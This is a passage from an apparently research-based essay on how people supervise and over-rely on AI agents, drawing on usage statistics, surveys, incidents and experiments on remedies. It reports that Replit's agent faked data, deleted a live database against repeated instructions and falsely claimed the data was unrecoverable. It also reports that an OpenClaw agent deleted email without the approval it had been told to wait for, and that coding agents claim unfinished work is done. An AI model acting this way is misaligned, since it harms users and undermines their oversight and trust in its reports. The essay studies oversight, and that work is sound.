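If trusting people are more likely than cautious people to keep using an agent, that alone could produce the whole rise in auto-approval. Suppose cautious people always auto-approve 10% of their sessions and trusting people 60%. If a fifth of new users are trusting, the average is 20%. If three-fifths of those who reach 750 sessions are trusting, the average is 40%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

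Bad experiences may also drive some people away. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, apparent novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These novices may have returned to the agent later, but if some never did, the remaining users would be disproportionately people the agent had served well.

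The work and the models changed as well. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software, writing and data analysis all grew. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who check a better agent less may be well calibrated. Researchers could avoid the effect of changing users by following the same people over time, but they would also need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong to tell whether those people's supervision had improved.

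Independent records don't show interruptions rising as agents do more. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, yet developers still interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4% to 5% of turns. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because *SWE-chat* tracks interruptions over calendar time, not by each user's level of experience. Interruptions are also a small part of supervision. Developers objected far more often after the agent had finished, sending an ordinary message to do so after about 46% of prompts.

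### Permission prompts and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent writes before starting a task.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's trial with planted dangerous commands is better evidence that people approve without reading.

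Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically the same, since a Python script can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off entirely.

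Someone who grants an agent a standing permission is judging its future actions by its past ones. After approving 50 harmless scripts, they have good reason to find the next prompt tedious, but little evidence about damage that occurs once in 1,000 scripts. Once the standing permission is in place, they also lose the chance to catch a harmful script before it runs.

Plans are easier to review because the agent typically presents one for a whole task, in ordinary language, and the user usually has some idea of what it should contain. Anthropic's study of expertise found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, requests for the user to approve a plan made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Some of these interruptions may be what Anthropic counts as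 rejecting a plan.

Developers' own accounts of why they intervene fit this pattern. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. As a reason for stepping in, 65% mentioned that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% that it was about to run a risky command. Risky commands may be rarer, so the difference doesn't show that developers overlook them more often.

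People's attention therefore seems most useful for checking whether the agent has understood the job. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans, since they may reject a sound plan to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, and nobody knows how many bad plans they accept. A good plan can also go wrong in execution, as the bookkeeper's payment did.

### Harm in flagged sessions

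Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and sessions where an automated check reviewed each action. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones.

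These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10 of every 10,000 sessions of each kind, manual and automatic, and the system flags all of them. If it also flags 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless automatic ones, the shares are 10 in 160 and 10 in 420, or 6.3% and 2.4%. The published gap could appear even if both arrangements were equally safe. It could also understate a real difference if the system flags more harmless manual sessions than automatic ones.

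Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The sample includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the grader may have missed some of the same harms as the automated check. Anthropic also does not say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions appeared in a prompt, and a standing permission could have let them through without one. The comparison shows that serious harm occurs under manual approval, but it is weak evidence of how much safer the automated check is.

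### How developers review agents' work

The 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) seldom watched an agent in real time. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users watch their agents closely. The developers put their effort into giving the agent instructions, agreeing a plan and reviewing the result. When they did notice trouble midway, it was often through a crude cue such as an unusually long run.

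Their reviews relied on shortcuts that catch visible failures but miss silent defects. Many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

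The interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Twelve of them worked at the same company. In Wu and colleagues' more recent survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. People may overstate how closely they watch, and habits may also have changed as agents took on longer tasks.

Developers in the survey who gave agents more freedom did not seem to make up for it with more caution elsewhere. They also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no clear sign that they used more safeguards. Careful review of code didn't clearly carry over to actions either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

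Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported and don't show that awareness makes people careless.

Records of finished work allow a rough check on whether people review unreliable agents more closely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin typically received one or two quick human reviews. Yet projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes and 14.5% of Devin's within 90 days of accepting them, compared with 11.5% of changes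 written by people. GitHub Copilot's pull requests received the most reviews, an average of 3.6, and projects reversed 12.5% of them.

This looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution, where a large difference in reliability produces little difference in scrutiny. But the agents may have had different tasks, and review records existed for only 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's. Reversals also depend partly on the reviews, since an error that a reviewer catches doesn't have to be reversed later.

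### Other companies and other kinds of work

OpenAI's records show people delegating larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. Codex had also become the main AI tool in OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so averages from January and July cover largely different groups of people. These figures don't measure how closely people check the work they delegate.

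Anthropic's autonomy study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half, and the rest included customer service, sales and finance. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They also describe single actions, so they can't show how anyone's reliance changed over time.

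Habits from supervising coding agents may not transfer well to other work. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, but in some other fields checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer who, like a programmer, lets an agent run and intervenes when something looks wrong may see far fewer signs of a problem.

### Errors that leave no record

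Most of these records capture an error only if somebody reacts to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The rate of such episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have made fewer errors, but the rate would also fall if developers noticed fewer of them. A growing share of the episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by saying it had finished when it had not. If a developer believes such a report, the log looks the same as it would after a success.

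To measure flaws without relying on anyone's reaction, Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers had accepted. It found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent had written nearly all the code, 0.15 where people and the agent had shared the work, and 0.12 where people had written everything. Developers objected to the agent's work about equally often in all three kinds of session, so their objections didn't reflect this difference. Kraishan, however, found possible security flaws in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than people's (4.6%).

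Disuse can also go unrecorded. Developers who discard all of an agent's work never publish the session, so it doesn't enter Baumann and colleagues' data. For this reason, *AgentLogs* (2026) criticises the dataset for leaning towards successful outcomes. Sessions scored an average of 73 out of 100 for success, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. Even when a rejection is recorded, the record may not show which error caused it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster and found that 37% of the rejected attempts had been closed within a day without any human comment.

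The best-known estimate of how many failures draw no reaction from users comes from chatbots. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model review 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no sign of a problem. Some of these users probably noticed the failure and left, so the figure likely overstates how many failures users missed. Most of the conversations also contained only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations that went wrong, users gave no sign of a problem about half the time.

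Estimating how many errors went unnoticed requires checking a sample of the work that people accepted. For an agent's actions, this requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited those actions.

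## Incidents and surveys

Incident reports describe errors in more detail than usage records do, but they cover only errors that somebody noticed and thought worth publicising, and they leave out the tasks an agent did correctly. They therefore can't show how common an error is, but some show what people had seen before they trusted a system and what they did after it failed.

### Invented court citations

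In 2023, the judge in the New York case Mata v. Avianca fined lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would probably spread widely and make other lawyers more careful. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, most of it fake citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025, and by about five a day after that.

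The growth doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless. If the number of court filings written with AI rises tenfold and the share with invented citations halves, there will still be five times as many cases. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented citations. The database includes people who represented themselves, many of whom may never have heard of the fines, and a few decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. But it omits invented citations that no court noticed. The count does show that well-publicised penalties were not enough to stop the error.

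Checking whether a cited case exists costs little. Suppose it takes $10 of a lawyer's time, and an invented case that reaches the court leads to a $2,500 fine. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the lawyer should look up every citation if more than one in 250 is invented, even before counting the damage to their reputation or their client. Invented citations are unattended errors, which almost anyone would recognise if they looked. They persist because they look right and most citations are real. If one citation in 50 is invented, a lawyer who looks up ten has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then stop looking.

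Sometimes the person who signs a document has little chance to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One of them, whom the judge did not fine, said he had received the brief at the last minute.

Some inventions are harder to catch than a fake case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained invented police testimony, which a search of case law would not expose. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who cited real cases but misquoted them. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired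 his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. To find this kind of error, someone has to compare the brief with the decision it cites. Charlotin's database probably underrepresents such errors relative to invented cases, because courts can detect an invented case with a single search.

### Deleted data and email

Most of the court cases involve text that a person could have checked before filing. In two well-known incidents, an agent caused harm before the user could object.

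Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, had been using Replit's coding agent for just over a week when it deleted his company's live database in July 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces an article from The Register that follows his posts day by day. On 12 July, Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July, he had run up more than $600 in extra charges, called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and said he wasn't angry about the cost.

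Shortly before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent all day covering up bugs with fake data and false reports, but he kept working with it. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Lemkin had assumed that the test version of his app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version. The agent also falsely told him that the data was unrecoverable.

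Lemkin's response shows how poorly a statement about trust can predict reliance. 80 Level quotes him saying "I will never trust Replit again", but he was using it again by 19 July. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive promised on 20 July to separate test databases from live ones, so Lemkin went back before the company had announced a fix. That same day, the agent broke another instruction to leave the code alone.

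Later that year, SaaStr (2025) described the agent as part of the team and reported that Lemkin had built more than ten apps with it and that people had used those apps over 750,000 times. He wrote this after giving a talk at Replit, so it is not a neutral review, but it is good evidence that he kept using the agent. His return to the agent on 19 July looks like misuse, since nothing had changed to prevent a second deletion. The later use is easier to defend because separate databases limit the damage an error can do, even if the agent errs as often as before.

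Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. This instruction had worked well in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to replace its record of the conversation with a shorter summary, which left out her instruction. The agent then began deleting email. Yue sent it four messages in about three minutes, three of them telling it to stop, then ran to the computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

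Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the tests had gone on for weeks and that Yue, the director, called trusting them a "rookie mistake". It is unclear whether she kept using the agent.

Weeks of success are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If Yue had run the agent 30 times without an error, she could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%, and only for small inboxes like the one she tested it on. The failure depended on the amount of email, so more tests in that inbox would have raised her trust without revealing the failure.

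Both users also relied on a written instruction as if it were a technical barrier. Yue had seen her agent follow hers for weeks, but nothing prevented the agent from deleting email once the instruction was gone. Lemkin concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze on code changes.

The two cases became famous partly because the losses were dramatic and the users had large audiences. Someone who cancels a subscription after a smaller loss is much less likely to write about it, so Lemkin's return doesn't indicate how often people come back.

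### Waymo's freeway ban

Passengers in a driverless car have little control over its driving. The company and its regulators also decide whether to rely on the car, and in November 2026 both decided to rely on Waymo's cars less.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes six occasions in April when its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software on all 3,871 cars that could make them, and began resuming the trips on 25 June.

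The failures returned when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident on another freeway involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only to California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Rides on city streets continued.

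Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes overall than comparable human drivers, and that nobody was hurt in the incidents behind the ban.

#### The case that this was disuse

If the 82% figure holds on freeways, moving passengers to cars with human drivers will injure more people. Suppose human drivers would have 50 injury crashes over the freeway miles that Waymo's cars would have driven during the pause. Waymo's cars would have had nine, so the pause would cause 41 more. Nobody would connect those crashes with the decision, whereas a video of a car driving among traffic cones spreads quickly. People also drive into closed lanes, but states don't ban human drivers from freeways for it. On this view, the department reacted to a conspicuous and unhumanlike error, much as the buyer did to the livestock invoice.

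#### The case that it was sound

The 82% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and the cars seldom meet a freeway closure, so the average can be very good even if they behave dangerously at closures. Yue's test on a small inbox likewise didn't show how the agent would handle a large one. Injury crashes are also a poor measure of a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone but could kill several road workers at once.

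The errors were not independent either. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share software, and in May seven of them made similar mistakes on the same day. According to Waymo's filing, all of the recalled cars had the defect. Most importantly, the November incidents happened after the company had updated every affected car, so they were also evidence about its ability to fix the problem.

The second case is stronger. The response was far more specific than the buyer's, because it removed the cars from the kind of road where they had failed and left them running elsewhere. California's restriction also ends when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. The pause may do less harm than the example suggests, since some passengers will take a Waymo by city streets instead of a human-driven car by freeway. But it could still become disuse if it outlasts the fault. To judge that, regulators would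 need Waymo's injury rate on freeways alone, and the rates at which its cars and human drivers each enter closed lanes.

### When use rises and trust falls

Lemkin used Replit's agent the day after saying he would never trust it again. Surveys show a similar gap between trust and use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers each year. Between its 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who distrusted the accuracy of their output rose from 31% to 46%. Only 33% trusted it in 2025. The most common frustration, which 66% mentioned, was answers that were almost right.

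This can be sensible. People use a tool if it saves them effort, which doesn't require it to be right most of the time. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. An agent takes 10 minutes of the user's time to instruct and 15 to check, and if its work is wrong, the user does the whole task by hand. If p is the chance that the agent is right, its expected cost in minutes is:

10 + 15 + (1 − p) × 60

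This is less than 60 whenever p is above about 42%. Someone whose estimate of p falls from 80% to 50% still saves time by using the agent. If checking then becomes faster, they may use it more than before, even though they trust it less. The calculation assumes they catch every error, which is least likely when the work is almost right.

Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use AI tools and 30 of those users trust them. A year later, 20 more have started, perhaps because their employers expect it, and only four of the newcomers trust the tools. Use has risen from 60% to 80%, while trust among users has fallen from 50% to 43%. Stack Overflow doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so its figures can't separate this effect from existing users losing trust. The figures also can't show whether users who lost trust had trusted the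 tools too much before, in which case their trust would now be better calibrated.

By contrast, in a survey by DORA, a Google research programme, the share of people working in software who had little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from 39% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while the share using AI rose to 90%. The two surveys reach different people and ask different questions, so a single figure for developers' trust in AI means little.

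Low trust doesn't guarantee that people check AI output, either. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, yet about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Some of that output may have been trivial, and people don't reliably remember how carefully they checked. Still, the result resembles Jones and colleagues' finding that students' doubts about a model barely changed how often they followed it. A company whose survey shows that staff distrust an agent therefore still has to find out whether they check its work.

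## Trials of ways to keep people checking

A company whose staff aren't checking an agent's work can give them practice with its errors, give them more information or change the order in which they work. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with systems that only give advice. Several remedies led people to reject more wrong outputs, but some also led them to reject more right ones.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

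People will reject more wrong outputs if they get better at recognising them, but also if they simply become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Here, a hit means rejecting a wrong output and a false alarm means rejecting a right one, so the false alarm rate is the same as the under-reliance rate. Sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

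The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent gets 10 of every 100 payments wrong, and his company is considering two remedies:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Wrong payments stopped (of 10) | Right payments stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
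| Before | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 4 | 9 |
| With remedy A | 60% | 22% | 1.0 | 6 | 20 |
| With remedy B | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |

Remedy B improves his judgement. Remedy A only makes him more suspicious, so he stops two more wrong payments but also 11 more right ones. Remedy A could still be worthwhile if a wrong payment does more than 5.5 times as much harm as delaying a right one. If a trial reports only how often people accepted wrong outputs, readers can't tell whether its remedy worked like A or like B.

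### Practice with failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it did fail during training, giving no alarm for two of the ten faults.

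In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard that it could fail, 80% didn't notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the second had from the training. The training therefore helped with the first failure after a long good run.

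The benefit was limited to the kind of failure that students had practised. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students in each group followed it. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

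The students who had experienced failures looked up about a third more information while the aid was silent. Looking at more evidence can raise d′, but Bahner and colleagues did not report false alarms, so the size of any improvement in judgement is unknown. A fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis did so even though they had called up all the readings that contradicted it. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training cannot prevent people from following faulty aids. The results on false diagnoses fit that view, but those on missed alarms suggest that training can at least reduce the problem.

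Practice can also backfire. In He, Bharos and Gadiraju's *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews, in which they judged whether the AI's advice was right, corrected its highlighting and received feedback. A control group judged eight reviews as usual instead.

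After the exercise, people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. People who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong 61% of the time, down from 64%. Overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

Participants could barely tell when to concede a disagreement. Before the exercise, they kept their own answer 64% of the time when it was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong, and the exercise did not improve their judgment.

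The exercise may also have given people the wrong impression of the AI, whose advice was right on only half of the debugging reviews. But the exercise may not have caused the decline, because He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared changes in reliance across all the groups, including the control group.

### Planted targets

An organisation can plant known errors in people's everyday work instead of training them in advance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on these displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle of the session or scattered through it. Both arrangements helped students find more of the rare Ts in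 the ordinary displays.

False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity improved. This is better than one might expect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hits and false alarms usually fall together when targets become rare, so a remedy that only reversed this prevalence effect would raise both. Both rose in Epping and colleagues' study when people saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images. False alarms were so rare in the letter task that a small rise would have been hard to detect, but a later eye-tracking experiment in the series also found no change in how readily people reported a target.

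The students improved, but the task took them longer. They searched a fifth more displays, with three seconds of feedback after each extra one, and took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary display contained no target.

The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Similarly, planting misspelt supplier names among the bookkeeper's payments might help him spot misspellings but not outdated bank details.

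Airport screeners can sometimes recognise the fake threats planted in X-ray images of bags because they look artificial. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners examined images from a European airport. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without such images, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%.

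The artificial images therefore made screeners look only slightly better than they were. But the researchers didn't compare screening with and without these images, so their results don't show how much the images help screeners find real threats.

### Warnings

Warning people takes much less effort than training them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in three experiments with a total of 616 people. Participants classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples. All ten errors were on samples with the same mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light.

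There were only two possible answers, so participants who misclassified a sample had either accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The table compares the samples on which the AI was always wrong with samples of the opposite mix, on which it was always right. The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Experiment | What participants read about errors | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
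|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 2 | Nothing | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3 | Nothing | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |

In the first two experiments, warned participants rejected more wrong advice and hardly any more correct advice, so their judgement improved. In the third, which used the same warning as the second, the warning had no significant benefit while the AI was on. Participants with the AI misclassified about a third of the samples on which it was wrong, whether or not they had read the warning. A control group working without the AI misclassified 4% of the same samples.

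In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong did significantly better than those who read nothing, but not significantly better than those who read that 80% were correct. This is weak evidence for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that telling people the error rate works better than telling them the accuracy rate.

The second and third experiments also tested whether the type of error matters. For some participants, the AI wrongly classified healthy samples as diseased, and for others it wrongly classified diseased samples as healthy. The type of error made no significant difference to how often participants followed the AI's wrong advice. But the participants weren't clinicians and no real patient depended on their answers, so they had little reason to treat a missed disease as worse than a false positive. The result is therefore weak evidence about work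 where one kind of error does far more harm than the other.

These conditions also favoured warnings, because the AI's errors all followed one pattern and anyone who counted the cells could see them. The instruction to be sceptical of an AI whose accuracy gradually declined had no clear overall benefit. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies for reliance on a language model's advice, including the permanent disclaimer that reduced over-reliance. None significantly improved people's ability to rely on the model only when they should.

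### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

People often need to know something about an answer before they can check an explanation of it, even though explanations are supposed to help them check the answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to work out someone's profession from a short biography. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about the profession without the AI's help.

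On easy biographies, people with explanations accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people with explanations accepted slightly more wrong answers. This pattern was only just significant (p = 0.039), and it wasn't significant when Zhang and colleagues looked at whether people chose the right profession (p = 0.118). They analysed only cases where the AI was wrong, so the explanations may have helped people recognise errors on easy biographies, or may simply have made them more suspicious of the AI there.

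*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 people, measured reliance on both right and wrong answers. Explanations made people rely more on both. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanations were inconsistent. The result for inconsistent explanations fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers noticed contradictions more often than missing steps.

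A system can also state how uncertain it is. In an experiment with 404 people (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*), participants agreed with a language model less often and answered more accurately when it used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal wording had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The higher accuracy doesn't prove that people's judgement improved, because rejecting more answers indiscriminately also raises accuracy if the model is wrong often enough.

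A more recent trial found no benefit from a numerical score. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time answered "match" or "mismatch". In one of the three experiments, it also gave a similarity score. Scores above 60% counted as a match, so a score near 60% indicated a close decision. Overall, participants performed about the same whether they saw the score automatically or only if they asked for it.

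When the score was optional, people asked for it in 20% of cases where the AI was wrong and 12% where it was right, so they had some sense of which answers were doubtful. But after asking, they agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right. They had probably asked because they already disagreed with it, and the score did not change their minds. Comparing across experiments, Kokje and colleagues found that people did better when they asked for a plain answer than when they asked for a score.

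### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means changing a procedure so that people have to think before they accept advice. A system can delay its answer, show it only on request or ask people to decide first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who decided first accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation.

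Spillner and colleagues' own experiment found the opposite. Their 298 participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students. Half made a prediction before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. They accepted significantly more of the wrong advice than participants who saw the advice immediately, and their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

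Deciding first raised overall agreement with the AI's advice by less, and that rise could have been due to chance. Most of the extra agreement was therefore probably with wrong advice, which would mean people's judgement got worse. The researchers suggest that the effort of deciding first left people more open to the AI's suggestion. But only four recommendations were wrong, so the result may depend heavily on the particular students they were about.

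Another of Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiments tested a variation in which people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The published shares of each kind of decision imply these rates:

| When people saw the AI's answer | Final decision went against a wrong AI answer | Final decision went against a right AI answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 72% | 6% | 2.1 |
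| After deciding, and only if it disagreed | 62% | 4% | 2.0 |

Having people decide first left their judgement about the same but shifted their final decisions towards the AI's, even though people who saw the AI disagree with them kept their own answer more than half the time. This happened because the person made the same mistake in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong. The system prompted a second look only after a disagreement, so in these cases it showed nothing and the person had no reason to check again.

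In a third face-matching experiment, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, which they did in 27% of cases. Compared with people who always saw the answer, they made more mistakes when the AI was right and slightly fewer when it was wrong, though the second difference could have been due to chance. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well.

### Remedies tested with agents

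None of these trials used an agent. The best-tested procedure for agents is to have them stop and ask permission. People blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions in Yan's short experiment than in Anthropic's trial. But neither result shows how well people distinguished unwanted actions from acceptable ones, because that also depends on the share of acceptable actions they blocked.

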